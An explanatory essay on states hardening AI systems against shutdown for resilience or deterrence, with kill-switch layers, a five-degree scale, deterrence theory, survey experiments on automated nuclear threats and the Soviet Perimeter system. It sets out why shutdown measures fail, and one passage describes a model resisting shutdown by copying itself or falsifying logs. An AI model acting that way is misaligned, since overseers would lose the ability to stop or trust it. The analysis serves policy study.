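# Could States Deliberately Make AI Systems Hard to Switch Off for Deterrence or Resilience?

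## What does it mean for a state to make an AI system hard to switch off?

An AI system has an off switch if someone can stop it. They might do this by cutting its electricity, by taking away its computing power, network access or credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses to get into other systems), or by giving it a valid order to stand down. A government may want to prevent an enemy from using these switches. The usual word for this is hardening, which means changing a system so that it keeps working when someone tries to disable it. A state might harden a system for resilience, so that it survives an attack, or for deterrence, so that rivals expect it to act whatever happens to the country's leaders. In either case, the state may also lose its own ability to stop the system.

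Suppose a government runs a cyber-defence AI at four sites. Its agents, which are programs that act on their own, watch the networks of hospitals, power companies and ministries, block intruders and repair weak software. Because the system is an obvious target, the government gives each site its own generators and a full copy of the model, arranges for the other sites to take over when one fails, and has the software ignore any stop order that lacks a valid digital signature. These protections raise the question of who can still stop the system.

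The case of the four sites is invented, but Britain is planning something similar, and on paper this nearest real counterpart lets the owners switch the system off. *Cyber Shield* (2026), from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, describes a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response". The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that pairs of agents would work across critical infrastructure, one probing for weaknesses and the other defending, "under the control of the organizations that own them". In May 2026, Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* gave GCHQ's target, but the more detailed plan that followed had no timeline, and fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities does not yet exist. The NCSC also tells anyone who runs AI agents that they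 should always be able to "pull the plug" at once, as Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports.

### The layers, and who holds a switch at each

An AI system can rarely be switched off from a single point. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a policy explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes "intervention levels" that run from hardware up to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical means to carry out a shutdown, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of what US authorities could do about an AI system that had escaped control, arranges similar measures as a ladder of six rungs and lists why each might fail. The table below regroups these rungs by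 layer and adds human authority, which is not a separate rung because every rung needs somebody to decide.

| Layer | How to stop the system there | Who can usually do it | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | On-site backup power |
| Chips and data centres | Shut down anything from one chip to a whole building | Data-centre operator | An unwilling or unreachable operator; other sites that take over |
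| Network links | Disconnect the site from the internet or from other sites | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre operator | A single path that somebody missed |
| Credentials and model files | Revoke keys and accounts; withdraw the model | Developer, cloud provider | Credentials nobody knows about; copies on other people's machines |
| Human authority | Give a valid order to stand down | Duty staff, commanders, ministers | Nobody with authority is alive, within reach or in agreement with the others |

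How hard an AI system is to switch off depends mostly on how far it has spread. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says "it could be trivially easy" if the system is confined to one building. On a global scale, it might mean shutting down the internet. Removing the model files may not stop an agent, according to the same article. An agent consists of a model plus a harness, the short program that gives the model its memory and tools, and a harness that loses one company's model can switch to another's. A state that wanted its agents to keep running could set them up to do this.

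Developers are also working on the hardware layer and the layer of human authority. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid licence. Whoever issued the licences could then switch off any such chip. The article also describes an arrangement at OpenAI in which staff who receive an alarm must pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The important feature is that the agent is stopped if doubt remains, whereas a hardened military system might keep running by default.

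Five parties might be able to switch off the four sites. The most obvious is the operator, whose engineer on shift can shut down one site, though the other three will then pick up its work. The political leadership has the authority to stop everything but depends on other people to do it. Colgan and colleagues criticise current US proposals for settling who should decide while neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The stalled Kill Switch Act, described in The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), would give political leaders a say by requiring AI companies to build a means of quick shutdown that the Department of Homeland Security could use.

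The model's supplier can also switch the system off, and the supplier's government can order it to do so. In June 2026 the US government sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reported. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A foreign government that relied on either model for cyber defence would have lost access to it through an order to which it was not a party.

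The last party is the enemy, who has no authority to switch the system off but may try to seize any of the means of doing so. An enemy can cut the power or the cables, steal the credentials, forge an order to stand down, or kill the people who could give a real one. Most of the difficulty arises because the owner's options are largely the same, so blocking the enemy can also block the owner.

### Two motives, and why only one needs an audience

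Resilience is the simpler of the two motives. Estonia has thought about it longer than most states, having faced cyberattacks from a much larger adversary since 2007. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg et al., 2026), a doctrine that Estonian officials wrote with people from industry and academia, aims to make incidents non-decisive rather than to make the country invulnerable. An attack may succeed in places without breaking the country. For the four sites, this means that if one is lost, the other three keep running.

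A backup can make a system more resilient without anyone knowing about it. A hidden fifth site keeps the system running whether or not the enemy has heard of it, and probably works better if he hasn't, since he cannot aim at it. But a machine that would retaliate for an attack does not deter a rival who is unaware of it, and has little effect on one who thinks the threat is a bluff. Deterrence therefore depends on credibility, which is how likely the threatened state thinks it is that the threat will be carried out. A state can raise its credibility through commitment, which means removing or penalising its own later choices so that others expect it to follow through. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, covers both the benefits and the dangers of commitment. Parties that cannot make credible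 commitments may miss agreements that would benefit them all, but the survey also lists threats, extortion, and rigid or mistaken commitments among the dangers. It suggests studying remedies such as keeping humans involved and limiting the power to commit.

Deterrence and resilience overlap as motives, because resilience that a state advertises also deters attacks. The Estonian doctrine is public, and part of its purpose is to deny attackers the political gain that makes a country worth attacking. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, in which a rival holds back because it expects its attack to fail. The state can keep its own off switch, since the rival only has to believe that it cannot turn the system off itself. Deterrence by punishment requires the rival to believe that the system will hit back, perhaps even after a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill or cut off a state's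 leaders so that nobody can order retaliation. An off switch in the leaders' hands can then look like a weakness, because the rival may hope that they will use it or can be forced to.

A state that wants deterrence has strong reason to publicize its system, and some reason to exaggerate, whereas a state that only wants resilience can stay silent. Other countries may then not notice if that state ends up with a system it cannot easily stop.

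### Hard for the enemy, hard for the owner

An AI system is adversary-resistant if an enemy has difficulty disabling it while its owner can still stop it. It is owner-resistant if the state that runs it has difficulty stopping it, whether by design or as a side effect of other protection. A government that tries to build an adversary-resistant system may end up with an owner-resistant one, because most protective measures respond to an event regardless of who caused it. For example, a backup generator starts when the voltage drops, whether a missile has hit the substation or a minister has asked the utility to cut the line.

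Colgan and colleagues document that example, reporting two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. This is one reason they consider cutting grid power at best a weak backstop for the US government. The finding applies only partly to state-run systems, because the study concerns private facilities, where officials would also need legal authority and would probably have to go to court. A ministry that owns the building can send someone to turn off the generators, provided it can reach the building and the people inside obey.

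Copies work in a similar way. Four sites that cover for one another protect the system against the loss of any one of them, but the owner must also stop all four at about the same time. Digital signatures seem better because the owner has the key and the enemy doesn't, so the sites can accept genuine orders and reject forged ones. But if an attack destroys the command centre and the only copies of the key, the sites will reject the government's genuine orders too.

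So how safe a measure is for the owner depends on whether the owner keeps a route to the system that the enemy cannot block or copy, and whether that route still works during an attack.

### Five degrees

"Hard to switch off" covers anything from a data centre with good locks to a doomsday machine. A scale of five degrees helps distinguish these cases, with the four sites as the example throughout.

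1. Enemies cannot stop the system, but the owner can. The sites have guards and generators, and one signed order from the operations centre halts all four.
2. The supplier cannot stop it either. The government keeps the model files on its own machines, so the company that trained the model has no means of withdrawing it.
3. The system runs on when it loses contact, so the owner can stop it only while connected. A site with severed cables goes on blocking intruders under its last instructions until somebody restores the link.
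4. After the loss of the leadership the system acts on preset conditions, but a person can still veto. If the capital falls silent and sensors report an attack, the AI prepares a cyberattack in return, and a duty officer can cancel it.
5. Nobody can stop it once someone has armed it. The same system launches the same attack, and the officer has no veto.

Several older terms apply to particular degrees. At degree 3, a system that stops when it loses contact with its commanders is fail-safe, and one that proceeds is fail-deadly. "Fail-deadly" comes from nuclear strategy, but the same logic applies to software that repairs hospital servers. Degree 4 requires pre-delegation, in which leaders authorize subordinates or machines in advance to act under stated conditions. A dead hand is a system that enables or carries out retaliation after the leadership has been lost. It may be at degree 4 or degree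 5, and most accounts of the usual precedent, the Soviet Union's nuclear system Perimeter, include a human decision. The popular image of degree 5 comes from fiction. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* opens with the 1983 film *WarGames*, which it describes as the story of an AI that takes over the American missiles and that nobody can turn off. There is no public confirmation of a real AI system at degree 5.

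The scale is imperfect. Shutting out the supplier does not reduce the owner's control and may well increase it, and a system can keep running without contact (degree 3) while still depending on a foreign company for its model. The scale also leaves out time. Given a week, almost any government could send soldiers to four known buildings and cut every cable. But if the system needs only ten minutes to do what the government wants to prevent, that shutdown would come too late, so the degree should reflect what the owner can do before the system acts.

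### A hardened system and a model that resists by itself

At all five degrees, people made the system hard to stop by buying the generators, writing the rules for lost contact and deciding whether the duty officer would have a veto. A model might also resist shutdown without being instructed to, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or falsifying its logs. That would be loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Colgan and colleagues distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary failure because the latter two "have owners who can be ordered to act". A system that a state has hardened also has such an owner, who may be able to stop it up to degree 4 but cannot at degree 5.

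From outside, the two may be hard to tell apart. Copies on unfamiliar servers, unexplained credentials and a data centre that stays up after a power cut could be the work of a runaway model or of a defence ministry. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that when participants played a US National Security Council committee facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. A government under attack would have to know whether to threaten the state that runs the system or offer it help.

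## Does giving up the power to stop make a threat more believable?

A threat to retaliate is less believable if leaders can switch off the system that would carry it out, because they may have good reason to do so. Retaliating would not undo an attack and might provoke a worse one, so a leader who thinks it over might decide to do nothing. The strategic case for removing the off switch is that it takes away that option.

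In theory, a state can make a threat more believable by giving up the power to stop the machine that would carry it out. Whether this would help an actual state depends on how sure its rival is that the machine exists, and on what the machine might do in the years when nobody attacks.

### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). *Delegating Destruction*, a study of automated nuclear threats by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), starts from one of his examples, the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent the crash. The wheel is like an off switch, and the other driver has to see it thrown away,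 or both will keep driving.

Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of their study, retells his story of two climbers tied together on a mountain. One threatens to jump unless the other gives him what he wants. The threat is hard to believe, because jumping would kill them both. But he can step closer to the edge, where he might slip, because he only has to be willing to run some risk of dying. The other climber may give in before he slips.

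An automated retaliation system could frighten a rival in both ways. Once an attack meets the system's conditions for firing, nobody can be persuaded to hold back, as with the car that has no steering wheel. The system might also fire when no attack has taken place, as the climber might slip. A state that relies on commitment wants its system to be as reliable as possible, so that the rival knows it is safe as long as it does not attack. But if a state relies on the fear of an accident, it benefits when the system looks slightly unreliable, and so has less reason to fix it.

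Schwartz and Horowitz point out that other risky moves, such as giving launch authority to junior officers or putting missiles on high alert, still leave a person who must decide to fire. A computer does not weigh the consequences unless somebody programs it to. They quote another political scientist, Dan Reiter, who writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". They also concede that human choice never quite disappears, because somebody has to design the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it. Only degree 5 on the five-degree scale corresponds to the car without a steering wheel, because even at degree 4 a duty officer can cancel the attack.

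Commitment can also raise the risk of war. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) uses a formal model to compare two ways leaders can show that they mean what they say. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which are penalties, typically from voters, that a leader suffers for making a threat and not carrying it out. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they suffer audience costs only if they back down, whereas the money for mobilization is gone either way. But their ability to tie their hands also makes war more likely, because a leader who would otherwise have backed down may now fight.

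Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model. He recognised this as a puzzle, because the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real crisis. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered a possible answer. Mobilizing troops costs money and also improves the odds of winning, so it sinks costs and ties hands, and bluffing becomes possible in a model with both effects. An automated retaliation system similarly combines them, because building it costs money and switching it on restricts later choices. It restricts them more than audience costs do, because a leader who faces angry voters can still accept the damage and stop, while one who has armed a degree 5 system cannot. The warning about war therefore probably applies to it with more force.

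### The doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described an extreme version of this idea in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, in a passage Air Force Magazine later printed as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He asked readers to suppose that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device able to destroy all human life. It would lie thousands of feet underground, connected through a computer to hundreds of sensors across the country, and would go off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil. Apart from coding errors, which he already considered an important problem, the device seemed to be the ideal deterrent against a direct attack.

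Kahn then extended the doomsday machine to smaller offences. With his Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, the United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union and program the computer to blow up the world at any violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush out their own machine and code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since paragraph one of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. Nobody could settle the conflict if both sides had already given up control.

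Kahn rejected the machine mainly because of what would happen if deterrence failed. A failure, he wrote, "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Giving leaders control of the trigger would not have satisfied him either, because he doubted that any Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the world. He also thought many people would see building the machine as the most provoking thing a rival could do short of attacking. He believed most decision-makers would sooner make huge concessions or live with a large risk of surprise attack. He had similar but milder objections to a Homicide Pact Machine, which would automatically destroy only the two countries at war. He thought this idea was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

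According to a summary of his work from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he later founded, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. A machine probably can't be both fully inexorable and fully controllable. A state that removes its own off switch gives up control to make its deterrent inexorable.

An AI system that retaliated by shutting down a rival's banks or ports would kill far fewer people than a doomsday machine, so his objection about scale is much weaker here. A government that would never build a doomsday machine might therefore accept such a system. His objection that no one can intervene still applies, and the rival would still probably respond by building its own.

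### How sure the rival has to be, and what accidents cost

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a machine might strengthen a threat. Suppose a rival gains 40 from an attack if the victim does nothing and loses 60 if the victim hits back. If the chance of retaliation is p, the rival's expected gain is 40(1 − p) − 60p = 40 − 100p, so it attacks whenever p is below 0.4. Suppose a leader who is free to decide has only a 0.2 chance of retaliating. The rival then attacks and expects to gain 20. If a machine has a 0.95 chance of retaliating, a rival who was certain of facing one would expect to lose 55 by attacking.

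The rival cannot be certain that the machine is real, though. If it believes this with probability q, it puts the chance of retaliation at 0.95q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches 0.4 when q is about 0.27. So the state only has to convince the rival that there is a little better than a one in four chance that the machine is real.

If a duty officer can veto retaliation and would do so half of the time, the machine's chance of retaliating falls to 0.475. That still deters a rival who is certain that the machine exists, but the minimum probability a rival must assign to its existence to be deterred rises to about 0.73. If the officer would cancel more than about 58% of the time, even a rival certain that the machine exists would attack. A veto is therefore compatible with deterrence, provided that the rival has good evidence of the machine and expects the officer to let it act fairly often.

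The risk of accidents weakens the case for the machine. Suppose that without it, the state faces a 5% chance each year of an attack that would do 100 units of damage, an expected loss of 5 units a year. Even if the machine prevented every such attack, it could save at most those 5 units. If a false trigger would do 2,000 units of damage, by starting a war with a country that had done nothing, the machine is worth having only if the chance of a false trigger stays below 0.25% a year, or once in 400 years. No state could confirm such a rate by experience, because the system would have to run for about 1,200 years without a false trigger before anyone could be 95% confident of it. Developers would have to rely on tests and simulations, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that there is little real data on nuclear war with which to train such systems.

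A veto looks much better in this calculation. If the officer recognises nine in ten false alarms, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov recognised one in 1983, the machine is still worthwhile with a sensor error rate of up to 2.5% a year, ten times the limit without a veto. The veto removes most of the danger and leaves the threat intact if the officer cancels only false alarms, but cancelling at random would weaken the threat as well as reduce the danger.

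The calculation also leaves out the harm done if deterrence fails. A rival may attack anyway, either because it doubts that the machine will retaliate or because it wants the prize too badly to be deterred. The machine then carries out a retaliation that the leader would have refused four times out of five.

### What the British public and their politicians believed

There is no historical record of how governments respond to automated nuclear threats, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments. They registered their hypotheses in advance and tested them on two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament.

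In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. About half of the 800 people in the first survey read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that a computer would make it instead, and that Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said how much they would support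 crossing it.

Schwartz and Horowitz thought that the sentence about the computer's final decision might make an effect too easy to find, because a real system could well include an override. They removed it from the second survey, along with the matching sentence about Putin. The 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) saw the same shortened wording. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions of the threat, in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat, compared with Putin controlling it himself.

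| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Text on who makes the final decision | Included | Removed | Removed |
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher (p < .001) | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower (p < .05) | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower (p ≈ .02) |
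| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) also give a larger figure for the public's belief in the threat, over 13 points, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks. They mention a sample of over 1,000 people, so the figure may come from the second survey.

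In the first survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the other threat. Even so, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that many felt obligated to defend a NATO ally or thought Russia was bluffing.

The MPs' answers matter more because MPs are closer to actual decisions, and they fit the theory less well. Their support for crossing the line fell by 9 points, or about ten people in a group of this size. The p-value implies that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. Yet the MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39% in both versions. If automation works by making threats more believable, their estimate should have been higher when the threat was automated.

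Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have felt that backing down would be easier to excuse to voters when the threat came from an unprecedented machine. Both are plausible, but the surveys do not test either, and with so few respondents the result could also be partly chance. If the first explanation is right, an automated threat can make politicians back down out of fear even if they are not convinced it will be carried out.

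Automating the nuclear threat also affected the MPs less than making it explicit did. The surveys included a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report in the earlier version that moving from this warning to an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised the MPs' estimate by 3.62 points, and automating the threat added another 0.56. On a seven-point scale of willingness to back down, the explicit threat added 0.39 and automation another 0.18.

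A threat may also backfire by alarming its target into arming itself. Explicit nuclear threats made Russia seem more dangerous to the public, increased public support for defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. The researchers had expected automation to make this backlash worse, but found no significant difference between automated and human-controlled threats. They think opinions were already so strong after any explicit threat that automation could add little. If so, a state that has decided to make an explicit threat would provoke little extra hostility by automating it, at least in the short run.

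Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest", and they look small next to the invented example, where the machine raised the chance of retaliation from 0.2 to 0.95. If a rival reacted as the first public sample did, adding about 12 percentage points, the chance would rise only to 0.32, and the rival would attack even if it was certain that the machine was real. An effect of this size would deter only rivals who were already close to holding back.

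Applying these surveys to cyber retaliation is a further leap. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automated threats might work outside the nuclear field but leave the question to later research, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Nuclear retaliation is hard to believe in because it invites the destruction of the state that orders it, and a machine removes that doubt. But many governments might order a cyberattack in reply to a cyberattack anyway. If the leader in the example would retaliate half of the time, the rival would already hold back, and the machine would add only the risk of accidents. The surveys have almost no bearing on a data centre that only has to survive an attack, because nobody is using it to threaten anyone.

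The scenario also involves an aggressor that uses the machine to keep others from interfering. A state that wants to deter an attack on its own territory is in a stronger position, because most scholars accept that nuclear threats made for that purpose are believable without automation.

### Why a state cannot simply show the code

The experiments told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system, which skipped the hardest step, persuading a real rival. The obvious proof is the program's source code, which no state is likely to hand over. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that an enemy who read it might find a weakness, for instance by learning which signals the sensors look for and how to attack without setting them off.

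Even a state willing to take this risk could do little to prove that it had given up the power to stop. It could publish one program and run another, or run the published program and keep a hidden override in the hardware. A state can easily show that it has an off switch but has no comparable way to show that it lacks one. The rival also has good reason to suspect one, because leaders rarely like to give up personal control. In the example, a suspected veto that worked half the time raised the belief required from 0.27 to 0.73.

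States are strongly tempted to bluff, because a state that only pretends to have a machine gets the deterrence without the accidents. Suppose ten states claim to have one, making the claim carries no penalty, and a rival cannot tell which claims are true. If three of the ten are telling the truth, the rival puts the chance that any one claim is true at 0.3, just above the 0.27 needed to deter an attack, and the seven bluffers are as well protected as the three states with machines. If only two are telling the truth, the chance falls to 0.2, the claims deter nobody, and those two states have taken on the risk of accidents without gaining any deterrence.

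Schwartz and Horowitz list several ways a state could make its claim more persuasive. It could demonstrate the system in a test, stake its reputation on a public announcement, or send a private message to the rival's government. They add that people may more readily believe a leader who is losing a war, or an autocrat who is known not to trust his own army. A rival may also learn the truth from spies and intercepted messages, and a state caught bluffing once will have more trouble being believed the next time.

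Some governments might prefer to leave unclear whether they could stop the system, much as Washington is ambiguous about whether it would defend Taiwan. They would frighten rivals somewhat without having to defend an explicit claim. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a "reasonable non-zero probability" may be enough to make a rival consider backing down. The example only partly supports them, since the machine has no effect when the rival's belief is below 0.27. That threshold rises with what the rival stands to gain, reaching about 0.5 if the gain is 80 instead of 40.

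### Committing to the signal instead of the attack

A state may be able to bind itself without giving up the decision to fight. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that the state commit in advance to how it will signal. In the paper's model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants. Only the defender knows whether it is resolute and will fight for what it holds, or irresolute and will not.

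Defenders in this situation traditionally signal resolve by spending money, for example on exercises. A resolute defender must spend enough that an irresolute one would not bother to copy it. In one example from the paper, two thirds of challengers would hold back if they were sure that the defender would fight, and the irresolute defender values the prize at 0.8. Passing for resolute is therefore worth two thirds of 0.8, or about 0.53, to the irresolute defender, so the resolute one must spend at least that much to stand out.

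Sawada and colleagues change the order of events so that the defender publicly binds itself to a rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule might be "if we are resolute, we will hold a small exercise, and if not, we will do nothing". When the dispute comes, an irresolute defender cannot break the rule and hold the exercise anyway. The signal therefore only has to be visible, and with the paper's values its cost falls from 0.53 to 0.1, the smallest amount available.

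If the defender is more likely than not to be resolute, its cheapest rule is to do nothing when it is resolute and hold the exercise when it is not. The challenger then takes inaction as a sign that the defender will fight. With a 90% chance of being resolute, this rule costs 0.01 on average, compared with about 0.48 for the traditional signal. It works only because the challenger knows the rule and trusts the defender to follow it.

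Sawada and colleagues find that a state that can create large enough audience costs still does better by tying its hands than by using their design. But it may do better by forcing itself to fight in disputes it would otherwise have conceded. With the same values and even odds that the defender is resolute, war follows in one case out of six under the spending rule and one out of three if the state locks itself in. A machine without an off switch locks the state in more completely than any audience cost, and the model does not include the possibility that the machine fires by accident.

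The comparison reverses when audience costs are small. This may be the usual case, since there is little evidence that they are large enough to constrain leaders. A state that is unwilling to fight then bluffs, challengers know it might be bluffing, and some of them test a defender that turns out to be serious. The design of Sawada and colleagues then leaves the defender better off and makes war less likely. A rival that only half believes in the machine could test the defender in the same way.

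Laws could provide the commitment, and states already have similar arrangements. The American DEFCON system ties threat levels to predetermined readiness measures, and during the Cuban Missile Crisis Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would treat any reduction in readiness as a signal. Sawada and colleagues also suggest automated algorithms, which could trigger costly measures by issuing warnings, or even use up ammunition without hurting anyone, while leaders would still decide whether to fight.

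In return, an irresolute government would have to let the algorithm reveal during a crisis that the government was not going to fight, and in the model every challenger then attacks. Any leader in that position would want to override the algorithm, so the government would again have to prove a commitment, this time to leaving the signal alone. Sawada and colleagues leave the case of a defender who can tamper with its own rule to future research. The design also does little for a state that mainly fears a decapitation strike, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, because it leaves the decision to fight with leaders who may be dead by then.

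## How far have states gone in automating retaliation?

The Soviet Union went further towards automatic nuclear retaliation than any other state on record. It automated the sensors, the check for surviving leaders and the sending of the launch order, but left the decision to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet officials considered removing the officers, but no one has shown that they did.

### How Perimeter works

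Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter in the 1970s because military planners feared a decapitation strike. According to the exiled Kremlin critic Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, they worried that no order to retaliate would reach the missile crews. Very few people could give that order, so killing them might have left everyone else unable to respond. Perimeter entered service in January 1985. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that the Soviet government of the time believed President Ronald Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war.

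Podvig (2026), an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, argues in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that "Dead Hand" and "Perimeter" are not quite the same thing, though people often use the names interchangeably. Podvig uses "Dead Hand" for the general Soviet approach to retaliating after an attack has landed. Perimeter is a backup channel for sending the order. The distinction matters here because the channel is highly automated but the decision to use it is not.

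*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, sets out the conditions for retaliating without the leader. In order, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The supreme commander unlocks the system. When he learns of a possible attack he issues a preliminary command, which connects the links that carry launch orders. Probably at the same time, he authorises the command centres to retaliate without him.
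2. Equipment confirms that the command centres have lost contact with him.
3. Sensors register nuclear explosions on national territory, from seismic signals and other effects.
4. Officers at the central command centre or a reserve one decide to launch, using their own codes.
5. If the normal lines are down, command rockets take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

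Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a history essay, puts the number of duty officers at three.

Almost none of this rests on official information. The chapter draws on a few unclassified publications, chiefly by the American analyst Bruce Blair and by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. Blair was the first to reveal the system publicly, and Khodorkovsky names Yarynich as his source. Several accounts that seem to confirm one another may therefore all come from Yarynich. He was well placed to know, but these accounts should not count as independent evidence.

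Perimeter comes closest to degree 4 on the five-degree scale. It is somewhat safer than degree 4 because an officer has to give an order, rather than just not veto the launch. If the officers freeze, quarrel or distrust their instruments, the rockets stay on the ground. However, the leaders can't stop the officers once contact is lost, and the missile crews may have no say after the rockets take off.

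An incident from the 1970s shows why Soviet planners might have wanted to bypass the crews. Podvig says in Khodorkovsky's article that the central command post mistakenly sent a preliminary instruction to prepare missiles for launch. Only one command post followed the procedure, because most commanders suspected that something was wrong. Their doubts helped protect against error, but a planner who feared decapitation could also conclude that the crews might not obey a real order.

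The Soviet designers who gave officers more power to retaliate after the leader's death also made it harder for him to start a war alone. The equipment blocked him from ordering a launch until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, there would be no incoming missiles to detect, so staff at the central command post had to generate the signal by hand, on orders from both the supreme commander and the defence minister.

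### The automatic version that planners rejected

An earlier plan for Perimeter was much closer to a doomsday machine. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the leader would have activated the system at the first signs of an attack, and it would then have launched the command rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The leaders could have cancelled the launch after a false alarm, but only if they were alive and their message got through.

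But silence is poor evidence that a government is dead. A broken cable or a faulty receiver can also cause it, and under the rejected plan either could have led to a nuclear launch. When the planners decided how to deploy Perimeter, they recognised that an automatic system could become owner-resistant, because nobody might be able to stop the process once it had begun. They considered this dangerous and chose to require a human order instead.

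Fully automatic retaliation still had support among Soviet officials. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the defence industry department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for it had received too little attention. Under the proposal, the leaders would have switched the system to automatic when nuclear war seemed imminent and officially notified the adversary. The memorandum appears to be the 1985 Central Committee document that Podvig analysed in 2006. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises his conclusion that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic system but never built one.

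The memorandum is better evidence than most of what exists on Perimeter. An official in Belyakov's position would have had little reason to complain that a fully automatic system was being neglected if the state had already built one or was building it. Podvig also says that no document shows Perimeter ever working in a fully automatic mode, though a lack of documents proves less for such a secret system. The case that the Soviet Union kept people in charge is therefore fairly strong for 1985 but weaker for later years.

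### One developer's claim about today

Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter, has since claimed that Russia can retaliate automatically, an option the Soviet planners rejected. He returned to the project in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. In the newspaper *Veteran Missileman*, he wrote that Russia's leaders had virtually reliable technical means of retaliating in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. According to The Insider, he wrote in 2026 that a command bunker in the Urals had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

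Khodorkovsky says that in automated mode a person still makes the final decision, while in automatic mode the leaders activate the system in advance and it retaliates without further human approval if the programmed conditions are met. On this reading, the automatic mode would reach degree 5 once the leaders were dead or cut off. Until then they could presumably switch it back, and in peacetime it would be off.

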